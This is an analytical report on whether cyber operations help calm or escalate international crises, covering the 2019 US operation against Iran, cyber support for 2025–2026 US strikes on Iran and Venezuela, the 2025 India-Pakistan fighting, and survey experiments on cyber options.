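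The dispute over the target also affects whether the cyber operation was an alternative to the air strike. An attacker would want to disable missile launchers before or during an air raid, so an operation against them would probably have begun as support for the strike. Disabling a database of ships would not have helped the pilots. If the August account is right, the cyber operation was a separate response to the tanker attacks and would have made sense whether or not the strike went ahead.

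The strongest test of substitution is whether Trump would have let the strike proceed without a cyber operation. He and Bolton both explain the cancellation by the number of people the strike would have killed, which did not depend on the cyber operation. The operation may still have been a substitute in a weaker sense, because it gave the administration a response to cite when critics accused Trump of backing down, and that could have made the cancellation easier to accept. This is plausible, but neither Trump nor Bolton gives it as a reason.

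### The off-ramp theory

Five days after Iran shot down the drone, Valeriano and Jensen published *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* (2019). They rejected what they called a false choice between killing people and backing down completely, and argued that cyber options "give leaders an off-ramp to war". That November, they extended the claim in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), writing that cyber operations had so far tended to offer great powers such off-ramps. They later developed the idea into a theory and tested it with a 400-person experiment and a study of the June crisis.

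According to the theory, cyber operations are weak signals because their effects are usually limited and short-lived, and a government can deny responsibility. A state that uses one shows that it is willing to act but does not commit itself to a fight, so both sides keep room to bargain.

The second part concerns emotion. Deaths make people angry and put leaders under pressure to avenge them. A cyber operation normally kills nobody, and survey research suggests that the public is less inclined to answer one with force than to answer a bombing, even when the damage is the same. The target's leaders should therefore find it easier not to retaliate.

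The third part is about what the attacker gives up. An attacker can usually use the same access for sabotage and spying, and sabotage may lead the opponent to find and close that access. The attacker may also lose a tool it wanted to keep for another rival or a later crisis. Valeriano and Jensen infer that states will save their best capabilities and answer a provocation with lesser ones, which keeps the response mild. They also infer that states will usually combine a cyber operation with other measures, and will substitute it for them mainly when they see no sign that the rival is active in cyberspace.

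The June operation supports some of this. It killed nobody, and American officials did argue about the intelligence they had lost. Chesney adds that the loss may be smaller than it looks, since a careful intruder keeps several ways into a network and might use up only one. But the last prediction does not fit the case well. Valeriano and Jensen mention that American security firms had already noticed more hacking attempts from Iran, and the operation's reported target was a group of Iranian cyber spies. Valeriano and Jensen count the case as a success partly because Iran did not escalate in cyberspace afterwards. The theory sets a different condition, and Trump could not have known that Iran would not escalate when he approved the operation.

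### Signalling restraint

Lonergan and Lonergan (2022), in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises*, offer a related account that explains more about the target's side. An accommodative signal combines resolve with reassurance by telling the opponent that the sender will not ignore what happened but does not want the conflict to grow. Erica Lonergan applies the idea to June 2019 in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, written in early 2024. She accepts that cyber operations make poor threats, but argues that their mildness and secrecy make them useful for showing restraint, because the target's leaders can accept the damage without responding publicly.

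The United States never publicly claimed the attack, but unnamed officials told reporters about it and said that it would "impose costs". Lonergan reads this as a way of making sure that Iran noticed the signal. It partly undermined the secrecy that was supposed to help Iran's leaders, since anyone who followed the news could learn about the attack. Iran's leaders could still say that the attack had failed, and they did. That denial fits her theory, though Iran would presumably have said the same if the attack really had failed.

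A larger difficulty is that Iran received a very clear signal of restraint within a day or so of the cyber operation, when Trump announced publicly that he had called off an air strike to avoid killing 150 Iranians. Even if Iran's leaders felt reassured, their behaviour cannot show whether the announcement or the cyber operation reassured them.

Fischerkeller objects that the research behind the off-ramp claim covers only how the side using a cyber operation sees it. Valeriano and Jensen admit this in their article on Iran, where they ask whether the opponent will see such moves as attempts to avoid war or as aggression. Fischerkeller argues that a mild and reversible response looks weak, which would suggest that Iran would push harder. Some American officials had the same worry at the time, and told Barnes and Gibbons-Neff that Iran would most likely resume its attacks unless Washington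 re-established deterrence. Bolton publicly warned Iran not to mistake "prudence and discretion for weakness".

### Other reasons for Iran's restraint

Iran did not respond to the operation with force, and in late August the New York Times reported that there had been no significant covert attacks on tankers since 20 June. The off-ramp theory is one of at least five possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the cancelled strike left Iran with nothing to avenge. DW's *US struck Iranian military computers* (2019) quotes an Iranian military spokesman who warned that an American attack would be like "firing at a powder keg". No bombs fell, so Iran never had to decide whether to carry out the threat. On this view, the result would have been much the same if Cyber Command had done nothing. Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* emphasizes that the lost aircraft had no crew, which helps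 explain Trump's restraint more than Iran's.

Sanctions are a weaker candidate. Trump announced new ones that weekend, which may have helped him politically at home, but Iran was trying to get rid of sanctions, and American officials expected it to resume attacking ships to get them reduced.

Iran may also have been cautious for its own reasons. The Washington Institute, a Middle East research organisation, says Iran has long preferred "gray zone" methods, which do harm without starting an open war, and tends to return to them when a confrontation becomes dangerous. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, an academic article on when cyber operations calm a crisis, quotes a New York Times report that Iran's supreme leader had at one point blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States and allowed only cyber activity. But *The US Cyberattack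 on Iran*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that Iran's willingness to take risks reached a new height when it shot down the drone.

The last possibility is that the operation disrupted Iran's planning. If the Revolutionary Guard had used the database to pick tankers, losing it may have stopped the attacks by making them harder to plan. Officials said in August that the damage had lasted longer than they expected and that Iran had not recovered the data. Such disruption would be a success for Cyber Command, but it would not support the off-ramp theory, in which the operation helps because the opponent sees it as mild. Checking whether Iran resumed covert attacks after rebuilding the system would help test this explanation, but other events soon confounded the comparison.

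### How long the calm lasted

Iran seized a British tanker in July in retaliation for the detention of one of its ships. On 14 September, twelve weeks after the cyber operation, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran, which again denied responsibility. Reuters' *U.S. carried out secret cyber strike on Iran* (2019) reported that the United States responded with a second cyber operation in late September. The United States also sent thousands more troops to the region.

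Valeriano and Jensen treat the summer of 2019 and the following winter as two linked but separate crises, because six months lay between them. The September attack falls within those six months, and counting it makes the June operation look more like one move in a longer contest than the end of a crisis. The attack does not prove that the mild American response encouraged Iran, since the sanctions remained in place and gave Iran the same motive as before. Healey and Singh argue more generally that the longer an opponent takes to react, the harder it is to tell whether an earlier signal calmed it or provoked it.

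| Attack | Americans killed | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers and drone, June 2019 | None | Cyber operation and sanctions; air strike cancelled |
| Saudi oil facilities, September 2019 | None | Cyber operation and more troops |
| Rockets at a base in Iraq, December 2019 | One contractor | Air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia |
| Militia supporters attack the US embassy in Baghdad, December 2019 | None | Killing of Qassem Soleimani, January 2020 |
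| Iranian missiles at bases in Iraq, January 2020 | None | No military response |
| Drone attack by an Iranian-backed militia, January 2024 | Three soldiers | Air strikes, sanctions and cyber operations |

Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the part of the Revolutionary Guard that works with allied militias abroad. An American drone killed him on 3 January 2020, six and a half months after Trump cancelled the June air strike because it was expected to kill 150 people. Iran retaliated with a missile attack that wounded more than a hundred American soldiers. Hours later, an Iranian air defence crew on alert for an American counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

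American deaths seem to explain the choice of response better than the availability of a cyber option. Twice in 2019, when no American had died, Washington used a cyber operation without an air strike. It bombed after the contractor's death, and after three soldiers died in 2024 it both bombed and used cyber operations. Lonergan likewise suggests that the United States paired the two in 2024 because more was at stake. These few cases cannot establish a rule, and the killing of Soleimani followed an embassy attack in which no American died. But the cases give some reason to doubt that a cyber operation would satisfy a leader who had to respond to American deaths.

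### Why Iran is a poor guide to a nuclear standoff

Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2019, so the worst outcome Trump had to fear was a regional war, with missile and militia attacks on American forces and a threat to the world's oil supply. A leader facing nuclear retaliation has a stronger reason to avoid an air strike and might find a cyber option more attractive, but the opponent also has more reason to be alarmed by a cyberattack.

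For about two months, until a correction in August, mistaken or disputed public reports said that the United States had disabled computers that launch Iranian missiles. Iran had no nuclear forces, so it could not take the reports as the start of a counterforce attack against them. If newspapers had reported the same thing about North Korea during a standoff, Kim Jong-un would have had to consider whether he was about to lose his nuclear weapons, and a correction two months later would have come far too late.

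*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) uses the June operation as its example of "pressure release", in which a cyber operation gives a leader an alternative to force. According to the article, this is likely to work in periods of relative peace, or when both sides strongly want to limit a conflict. In an acute crisis, the effect is likely to reverse, because cyber capabilities seem most useful in a surprise attack and a government that thinks war is likely is tempted to use them early. In June 2019, Trump had just called off a strike to avoid a wider war, and American officials believed that Iran would hold off too. If both governments already wanted to step back, they might have done so even without the cyber operation.

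## Cyber operations alongside military strikes, 2025–2026

In June 2019 the United States launched a cyberattack on Iranian computers after calling off an air strike. Between June 2025 and February 2026 it combined cyber operations with military force three times: to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, to capture Venezuela's president and to start a war on Iran. Officials spoke about the cyber operations more openly than they used to, but they confirmed much less than unnamed sources told reporters.

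### Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025

On 21 June 2025 American forces attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. Seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, and a submarine fired cruise missiles. The next morning General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the organisations that had supported the strike. DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran’s nuclear facilities* (2025) reported that neither the command nor the Pentagon would elaborate. Former officials suggested that Cyber Command might have switched off air defences, caused a distraction elsewhere or listened for signs that Iran had noticed the bombers.

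In February 2026, The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) gave a fuller account, based on several unnamed officials. They said hackers had disrupted a military system connected to the three sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the American aircraft. Using intelligence from the NSA, the hackers attacked an "aim point", a single device on the network such as a router or a server, which was easier than breaking into a system inside one of the fortified sites. The officials would not say what kind of device it was, and the reporter left out other details at their request.

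The officials' account explains how a cyber operation could have protected the bombers, but it doesn't show that the bombers needed it. B-2s are hard to detect on radar. Other bombers flew towards Guam as decoys, and Axios reported that Washington had asked Israel to destroy Iranian air defences along the B-2s' route. Space Force electronic warfare units also helped protect the B-2s. Any of these could explain why Iranian missiles did not reach the bombers.

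Natanz was also the target of Stuxnet, which was meant as a substitute for bombing and so had to break the centrifuges itself. In 2025 the cyber operation supported a bombing raid that did the damage, so the hackers only had to weaken the defences for as long as the raid lasted.

### The Caracas blackout, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American commandos captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" as the force approached, to "create a pathway" for it. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes former officials and security experts who thought the blackouts looked like the work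 of military hackers.

According to SecurityWeek, unnamed officials went further, telling the New York Times that American hackers had cut the power and could restore it within minutes. They said cyberattacks had also interfered with air defence radar. By this account, most residents lost power only briefly, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had none for up to 36 hours.

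There is good evidence that physical damage rather than hacking caused the longer outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, with bullet holes, blown doors and leaking oil. Experts who looked at the images said the damage could account for the blackout by itself. Patrick Miller, who runs a company that secures power systems, asked why a force that was going to shoot at the substations anyway would also need a cyberattack. A Venezuelan engineer said her colleagues in the country had seen no general blackout, and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours.

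Both explanations may be true. Hackers could have opened switches for a few minutes to confuse the defenders while aircraft wrecked the substations that served the base. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that it had probably taken months to find the cyber targets and days to plan the physical ones, and that the United States had then used both kinds of attack in one night. But neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed by then that a cyberattack cut the power.

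The poor state of Venezuela's grid makes the case even harder to interpret. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, notes in the institute's *Layered Ambiguity* that one dam supplies 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity and that the grid had been failing for years. When most of the country lost power in 2019, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed neglect and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. Hurel concludes that cyber capabilities could have supported the forces that disabled air defences and captured Maduro in 2026, but could not have replaced those forces.

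### "First movers" in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", "layering non-kinetic effects" and "blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond" (*Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, a transcript from the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department). More than 100 aircraft followed, and American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Caine said the two commands had disrupted communications and sensor networks across the region and were still supporting the attack 57 hours after it began.

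Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* called this the most public acknowledgement so far of Cyber Command's part in a major operation. But Caine did not say which networks the two commands disrupted, how they did it, how long the disruption lasted, or how much of it was hacking. "Non-kinetic" also covers jamming, which drowns out a radio or satellite signal without entering anyone's computer. One expert in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran* suspected that Space Command had blocked Iran's satellite communications, but officials would not identify the systems they used. Caine's claim that Iran could not see, coordinate or respond effectively is hard to take literally, because Iran fired hundreds of missiles at American forces and their partners within the same 57 hours.

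The most detailed reports concern Israel. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Israel had been watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. One camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers parked at the compound of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The cameras and hacked phone networks helped confirm that he would meet his officials there on the Saturday morning. A cyber operation then disrupted mobile phones near the compound so that his guards could not receive a warning, and the strike killed him. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* adds that the CIA supplied intelligence on where he would be, and that Israel and the United States changed the timing of the whole attack to catch him.

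About four hours into the attack, Iran's government shut down the internet across the country. It often does so to control unrest, and Uren doubts that hacking was the only reason. But he concludes from the shutdown that the more a cyber campaign achieves, the more reason the victim has to disconnect. The Israeli sources also said that the cameras became less useful once bombs were falling, because people abandoned their routines and went to shelters.

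In Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace*, former cyber operators expected Cyber Command to turn mostly to gathering intelligence as the war went on. One said that a cyberattack is rarely much better than an ordinary bomb. He said Russia made a mistake when it attacked the Viasat satellite network at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The attack briefly cut some Ukrainian military communications, but the Ukrainians moved to Starlink, a better service whose traffic Russian intelligence could not read.

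The opening of the war was therefore close to ideal for cyber operations, because the attackers had spent years getting access, chose the moment, and needed the effects for only a few hours. A leader who wants to hold an opponent back through weeks of a nuclear standoff would need effects that last longer. Success at the start also did not end the fighting with Iran. CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026) describes Iranian missile attacks and American strikes on 2 June, more than three months after the war began.

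### The non-kinetic effects cell

The Pentagon has also changed how it plans such operations. On 28 January 2026 Brigadier General Ryan Messer, who helps oversee global operations for the Joint Staff, told senators about a new "non-kinetic effects cell" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). The Joint Staff had developed the cell over the previous six months so that cyber and other non-kinetic effects would be part of how it plans and carries out operations worldwide.

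Messer said that air operations centres had long included people who handled non-kinetic effects, but they sat in a back room, and planners usually asked for their ideas only when an operation was nearly ready. The new cell brings them in from the start, which gives cyber operators more time to gain access to a target.

Defense One's *US military used new 'non-kinetic' cell to guide cyber ops* (2026) connected the cell directly with the capture of Maduro. Messer's own words were more cautious. He said that the Joint Staff had been developing the cell in the months before the raid, but he declined to discuss the raid itself, so what the cell did that night is not public. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told the same hearing that the military was now "treating a cyber capability just like we would a kinetic capability", and named both Midnight Hammer and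 the Venezuelan operation as examples. (He also said that his command already uses AI in planning.)

### Could a cyber operation become a warning of bombs?

All this may have a cost for leaders who want to use a cyber operation as an off-ramp. The argument runs as follows:

1. The United States now regularly uses cyber operations to open the way for an attack.
2. Rival governments know this.
3. A government that finds hackers in its systems can't tell at first whether bombs will follow.
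4. It will therefore take such a discovery as a sign that bombs may be coming, and may get ready to fight.
5. A cyber operation that a leader intends as a restrained response is then more likely to alarm the opponent, and so is less useful for showing restraint.

A government might mistake a lone cyber operation for the start of an air raid. This is an inference from how the United States has fought, and there is no well-documented case of it happening.

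The first two premises have good support. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the January hearing, said that there would apparently never be another American attack without "some cyber activity to the left of it", meaning before it. Rivals can learn this from public statements. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, sees a new American policy of talking about offensive cyber operations instead of hiding them. The third premise follows because it is hard to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

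The fourth argument is weaker because most hacking does not lead to an air strike, even if hacking comes before every American one. The United States, itself a target of hacking, knows this. Hartman told the senators that Chinese hackers had got into American telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and that his people find them, report them and remove them. Nobody at the hearing suggested that this meant a Chinese air strike was coming.

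An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a government's analysts find a hidden intruder on 20 percent of ordinary days and on 30 percent of days just before an air strike, while hackers disable the country's radars on 1 percent of ordinary days and on 50 percent of days just before a strike. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives the following chances that a strike is imminent.

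| What the government can see of the opponent's forces | Before any discovery | After finding a hidden intruder | After hackers disable the radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No build-up | 1% | 1.5% | 34% |
| Large build-up | 40% | 50% | 97% |

The estimate changes a great deal if radars are disabled, but hardly at all if there is only a hidden intruder. The result depends on how often hackers disable radars when no strike follows. If that happened on 10 percent of ordinary days instead of 1 percent, the 34 percent in the table would fall to about 5 percent. If a state uses such operations only to prepare for bombing, its rivals learn to expect bombing when they detect one. The signal is more ambiguous if the state also uses them alone, as the United States reportedly did in June and September 2019.

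A target that can also see ships and aircraft gathering may learn more from a cyber operation about when an attack will come than about whether one will. Caine said that the United States had spent 30 days moving thousands of troops, hundreds of fighters and two aircraft carrier groups into place before the attack on Iran. Breaking Defense's *US objective is to keep Iran from projecting power outside own borders* (2026) also describes weeks of build-up. Iran did not need to detect a cyber intrusion to know that an attack was possible. The Venezuelan operation likewise followed months of military pressure.

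That would still be valuable, but only if the target noticed in time. Trump gave the final order about nine and a half hours before the attack on Iran began, and Caine did not say when the first cyber effects appeared. Khamenei met his officials above ground that morning, despite the build-up and years of Israeli access to the cameras outside. Either Iran had not found the intrusions or it did not treat them as a warning. The disruption of phones near his compound was meant to keep a warning from getting through.

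An earlier cyberattack hit Venezuela in December 2025, a week after American forces seized a tanker carrying its oil. The attack took down the website of the state oil company PDVSA and reportedly stopped deliveries. PDVSA blamed the United States, but outside researchers have not confirmed this. A newsletter on Lawfare expected Maduro to avoid giving Trump any excuse to escalate. Worse did follow, and even if Maduro took the attack as a warning, his forces could do little about it.

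These cases show that a target may miss the warning or be too weak to act on it, but neither country had nuclear weapons, so the cases do not show how a nuclear-armed target would behave. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack might act on a much lower probability of attack than one that can safely wait, and launching a missile that is already on alert takes far less time than preparing a defence against an air campaign.

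Lonergan sees the recent operations more favourably because, she told The Record, they are making cyber capabilities a routine part of military operations rather than something exotic and dangerous. If she is right, governments may come to react less strongly to cyber operations in general. She also warned against using Iran and Venezuela to predict a crisis with an opponent such as China.

The inference therefore holds best for operations that disable radars or military communications, since an attacker has an obvious reason to do that just before bombing. It is much weaker for hidden intrusions and for attacks on targets whose loss would not help a bomber, such as the shipping database that the United States reportedly attacked in 2019. A leader who wants a cyber operation to look restrained would do better to choose that kind of target and keep strike forces away during the operation.

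### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed states, were both targets of cyberattacks while they fought in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May began missile strikes under the name Operation Sindoor. Pakistan called its counterattack Bunyanum Marsoos. The two sides attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, a history of the crisis, notes that the conflict has no settled name, though some commentators call it the 88-Hour War.

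According to RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, Operation Sindoor was the first time cyber operations ran alongside an active military campaign between India and Pakistan. But volunteers carried out much of the activity, and some of the most dramatic reported attacks probably never happened.

The main claim of a state operation comes from Pakistan. Unnamed security sources quoted in The Express Tribune's *Security sources reveal details of Pakistan's massive cyberattack against India* (2025) said that the cyber wing of Pakistan's armed forces had disrupted Indian power and petroleum systems and disabled official email. They spoke five days after the ceasefire, when both governments were telling their publics that they had won. Pakistan may well have carried out some operations, since it has a military cyber division and had strong reason to use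 it. But no one has independently confirmed the effects that the sources described.

The evidence is better for attacks by hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause, with or without help from a state. *Digital War* (Samuel and Sharma, 2025), a brief from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, lists defaced websites at two army schools and Rajasthan's education department, as well as attempts to get into an army housing database and an air force job portal. Those attempts didn't reach classified networks. Onmanorama (2025), an Indian news site, reported that pro-Pakistan groups also targeted India's railways, its tax department and an aircraft manufacturer. Pro-India hackers leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority.

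The statistics on these attacks are hard to use. ThaiCERT's *CERT-In Issues Urgent Warning as Hacktivists Launch Cyber Onslaught Against Indian Systems* (2025) repeats a security company's finding that attacks rose by 500 percent against India and 700 percent against Pakistan after the shooting. The percentages mean little without the number of attacks before the crisis or any measure of the harm done. An attack that takes down a school website for an hour could count as much as one on a power station. ZeroFox's *Rise of Hacktivism Incidents amid India-Pakistan Hostilities* (2025) also warns that hacktivists often claim attacks that did not happen or exaggerate the effects to get attention.

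The best-known false claim was that a Pakistani cyberattack had hit 70 percent of India's power grid. Samuel and Sharma call it fake and treat it as part of a wider influence campaign. Their institute receives money from India's defence ministry, so it is not neutral. But the claim is implausible anyway, because a failure of most of the grid would have left hundreds of millions of people without electricity, and no government could have hidden that. Pakistan could still have disrupted some smaller part of the power system, but the public evidence is not enough to tell whether it did.

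Both governments would have found it hard to tell who was behind these attacks during the fighting. In *India-Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution*, Pytlak notes that neither country has an official policy for publicly attributing attacks, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence they require. An Indian police agency traced attacks to Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Morocco, but an attacker can route traffic through a third country. Pytlak also describes how the Russian group Turla took over the network of a Pakistani group that was spying on India, which made Turla's own spying look Pakistani.

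A mistake of this kind would be most dangerous if it involved nuclear facilities. In 2019 hackers attacked India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant, and some analysts suspected Pakistan, although security companies traced the attack to North Korea. The incident did not lead to fighting between India and Pakistan. If it had been discovered on 8 May 2025, India would have had only hours to decide whether Pakistan was attacking its nuclear facilities. Pakistan's own policy since 2021 has been to treat a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as an act of aggression. Pytlak recommends a cyber hotline between the two governments, which could let one quickly deny an attack, though this would help only if the other believed the denial.

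### Whether there is now experience

Fischerkeller wrote in his 2022 Atlantic Council essay that there was no experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May clearly met his definition of a crisis, but whether the two countries are peers is arguable. India has a much larger economy and much larger conventional forces, though their nuclear arsenals are similar in size.

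His statement is out of date if any hostile cyber activity counts, but only in doubt if the activity must be a confirmed state operation, because Pakistan's claims come from unnamed officials with a reason to boast. Pytlak accepts that both countries used cyber operations in the fighting, but qualifies this with "at least as acknowledged in public media reporting".

Fischerkeller was mainly concerned with whether a cyber operation could serve as an off-ramp, and the crisis adds very little evidence on this question. Both countries used missiles and aircraft, and there is no evidence that either leadership chose a cyber operation in place of a strike. The reported cyberattacks accompanied or followed the use of force. Neither the fighting nor the ceasefire shows whether they escalated or calmed the conflict. At most, the crisis shows that two nuclear powers at war can carry out a great deal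 of low-level hacking without it obviously driving them towards nuclear use. This gives the doubters some support, but the reported targets were websites, tax records, email, fuel and power, not nuclear command systems.

Fischerkeller's reasons for expecting trouble still apply. One is that states have few shared ideas about which cyber operations are acceptable in a crisis. This is true of India and Pakistan, since India has not published its view of how international law applies in cyberspace and Pakistan's published view includes little about what a proportionate response would be. Another is that operations can spread further than the attacker intended. The victim might accept this as an accident in ordinary times, but Fischerkeller expects it to look suspicious in a crisis.

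He advised the Pentagon to rely less on stand-alone cyber operations for managing crises. He argued that it should use cyber capabilities in everyday competition before a crisis, and in combination with other forces once a war has begun. The operations against Iran and Venezuela largely follow his advice to combine cyber capabilities with other forces. They are evidence that cyber operations can help an attack once a leader has decided on one, but not that they can help a leader avoid one.

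## Experiments on whether a cyber option calms a crisis

Nobody can know what Trump would have done in June 2019 without a cyber option, but experiments can offer some evidence of how having one affects decisions. Researchers describe the same crisis to two groups, offer cyber options to only one, and compare what the groups choose. The participants do not have a president's responsibilities or information, but real crises do not allow such a comparison.

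### The 400-person experiment

Valeriano and Jensen tested their off-ramp theory by giving 400 people packets that resembled briefings for the US National Security Council, where the president discusses foreign and military policy with senior advisers. The packets described a growing crisis between Green and Purple, two fictional states with nuclear weapons. The participants included 213 students in advanced politics classes, 100 members of the military (most often majors) and 40 people who worked on foreign policy in government.

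The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of four groups. Two groups could choose cyber responses and two could not. Within each pair, one group believed the rival had used cyber operations in the crisis, and the other saw no sign of this. Participants first stated whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate.

| Group | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Unsure |
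|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival cyber activity, cyber options | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| No rival cyber activity, no cyber options | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 |
| Rival cyber activity, cyber options | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 |
| Rival cyber activity, no cyber options | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 |

When the rival seemed inactive in cyberspace, 57 people with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 28 without them. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. When the rival seemed to have used cyber operations, the calming effect disappeared, with 41 people preferring to de-escalate in the group with cyber options and 44 in the group without them. This matters for a real standoff because most of the states that hack each other also have nuclear weapons, and a leader would probably assume that the rival was active.

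Only 20 of the 400 participants wanted to escalate, and having cyber options did not noticeably change how many did. The groups differed in how many wanted to calm the crisis and how many wanted to match the rival's move. Because so few participants wanted to escalate, the experiment is weak evidence about leaders who are already inclined to attack.

The order of the questions is a further problem, because participants stated their preference before they reviewed the available responses. Fischerkeller criticises a related survey by Valeriano and Jensen for the same reason. He argues that people who already wanted to de-escalate then picked cyber options that the researchers had labelled de-escalatory, which does not show that the options calmed anyone. In the 400-person experiment, it is also unclear how options that participants had not yet reviewed could have produced a 29-point gap. Participants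 may have looked ahead, or learned earlier in the packet that they had cyber capabilities. Valeriano and Jensen do not discuss this.

### What participants chose

A second measure avoids the problem because it uses the responses that participants chose. Each person recommended a plan of three responses from lists of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Every list had six steps from mild to harsh, and the groups with cyber options also had a cyber alternative at each step. The researchers added up the steps in each plan and counted the plans that scored above average for escalation.

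| Plans above average for escalation, out of 100 | With cyber options | Without cyber options |
|---|---|---|
| No rival cyber activity | 30 | 41 |
| Rival cyber activity | 29 | 48 |

People with cyber options made milder plans in both situations. The gap was 19 points when the rival had used cyber operations, even though cyber options had made no difference in that situation to what people said they wanted. Without rival cyber activity, the gap was 11 points, which could be due to chance. Across both situations, 59 of 200 plans scored above average with cyber options and 89 of 200 without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that cyber options made plans milder, but its two measures give conflicting results on whether the rival's own hacking matters.

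Valeriano and Jensen also tested their prediction that cyber options would replace other measures mainly when the rival seemed inactive in cyberspace. When the rival seemed inactive, 11 of 21 escalatory responses involved a cyber option, compared with 6 of 35 when it seemed active. The numbers are small, but they fit the prediction.

They had also predicted that people who escalated would use cyber operations as complements to other measures. Of the 17 participants whose escalation involved a cyber option, 16 drew on more than one of the four lists, but so did 199 of the 200 participants who had no cyber options. Most people seem to mix measures when they can pick three, whether or not one is a cyber operation.

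### What counted as a cyber option

The cyber options in the packets were mostly mild. A popular one was to use up old exploits to disrupt the rival's networks and warn that the crisis could get worse. Another was to trick people into giving up access, then expose politically sensitive information. Seven responses replaced a military measure with a cyber one when the rival seemed inactive. In four of these, the participant chose to compromise individual soldiers' personal data, for example through identity theft. The conventional alternative at that step was a public show of force by ships and aircraft.

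These participants were therefore giving up a show of force rather than an air strike. None of the popular options would have disabled a missile launcher or an air defence radar. Stealing soldiers' identities would not destroy a target, so the experiment cannot show whether a cyber operation would satisfy a leader who wants to destroy one.

Valeriano and Jensen also decided how escalatory each option was. They treated stealing soldiers' identities as equal to a show of force, but a real rival might find it less threatening, or more insulting. The experiment could not test this because it ended after one decision and nobody played the rival's response. They acknowledge that they did not test what happens over a series of disputes.

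The experiment also could not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because both states had them in all four groups and the sample was too small to add groups in which they did not. Fear of nuclear war may explain why so few people wanted to escalate. If so, the participants might have been just as cautious without cyber options. But people might also escalate more readily against a rival without nuclear weapons, in which case cyber options would have more escalation to prevent.

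### The same design with a public survey

Valeriano and Jensen presented a similar crisis to the public in the survey that Fischerkeller criticises. They described the survey in their 2019 Atlantic Council brief. YouGov polled about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019. Green and Purple were again nuclear-armed rivals, and the survey again varied whether the rival had used cyber operations and whether cyber responses were available.

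| Percentage who preferred to de-escalate | No rival cyber activity: with / without cyber options | Rival cyber activity: with / without cyber options |
|---|---|---|
| 400-person experiment | 57 / 28 | 41 / 44 |
| American public | 41 / 40 | 37 / 37 |
| Russian public | 55 / 46 | 52 / 51 |
| Israeli public | 44 / 48 | 46 / 50 |

The large effect in the 400-person experiment almost disappears among the American public. Nationality can't easily explain this, since about three quarters of the 400 participants were US citizens. Students and officers may think about crises differently from the general public, or people may answer differently in a live session than in an online poll. Russians with cyber options de-escalated more, but the gap was only about 8 points, which is close to what chance could produce. Israelis with cyber options de-escalated slightly less. The survey groups had about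 250 people each, which should have been enough to detect an effect anywhere near 29 points.

The survey offers some support for substitution. Among Americans who preferred a proportional response, 110 chose a show of force when they had no cyber options, and 66 when they had them. But adding options to a list tends to draw choices away from those already on it. Secret diplomatic warnings, propaganda and sanctions against individuals also lost between 20 and 32 percent of their American supporters when the cyber options were added. The show of force lost 40 percent, so cyber options may have replaced it to some extent, but probably by less than the full 40 percent.

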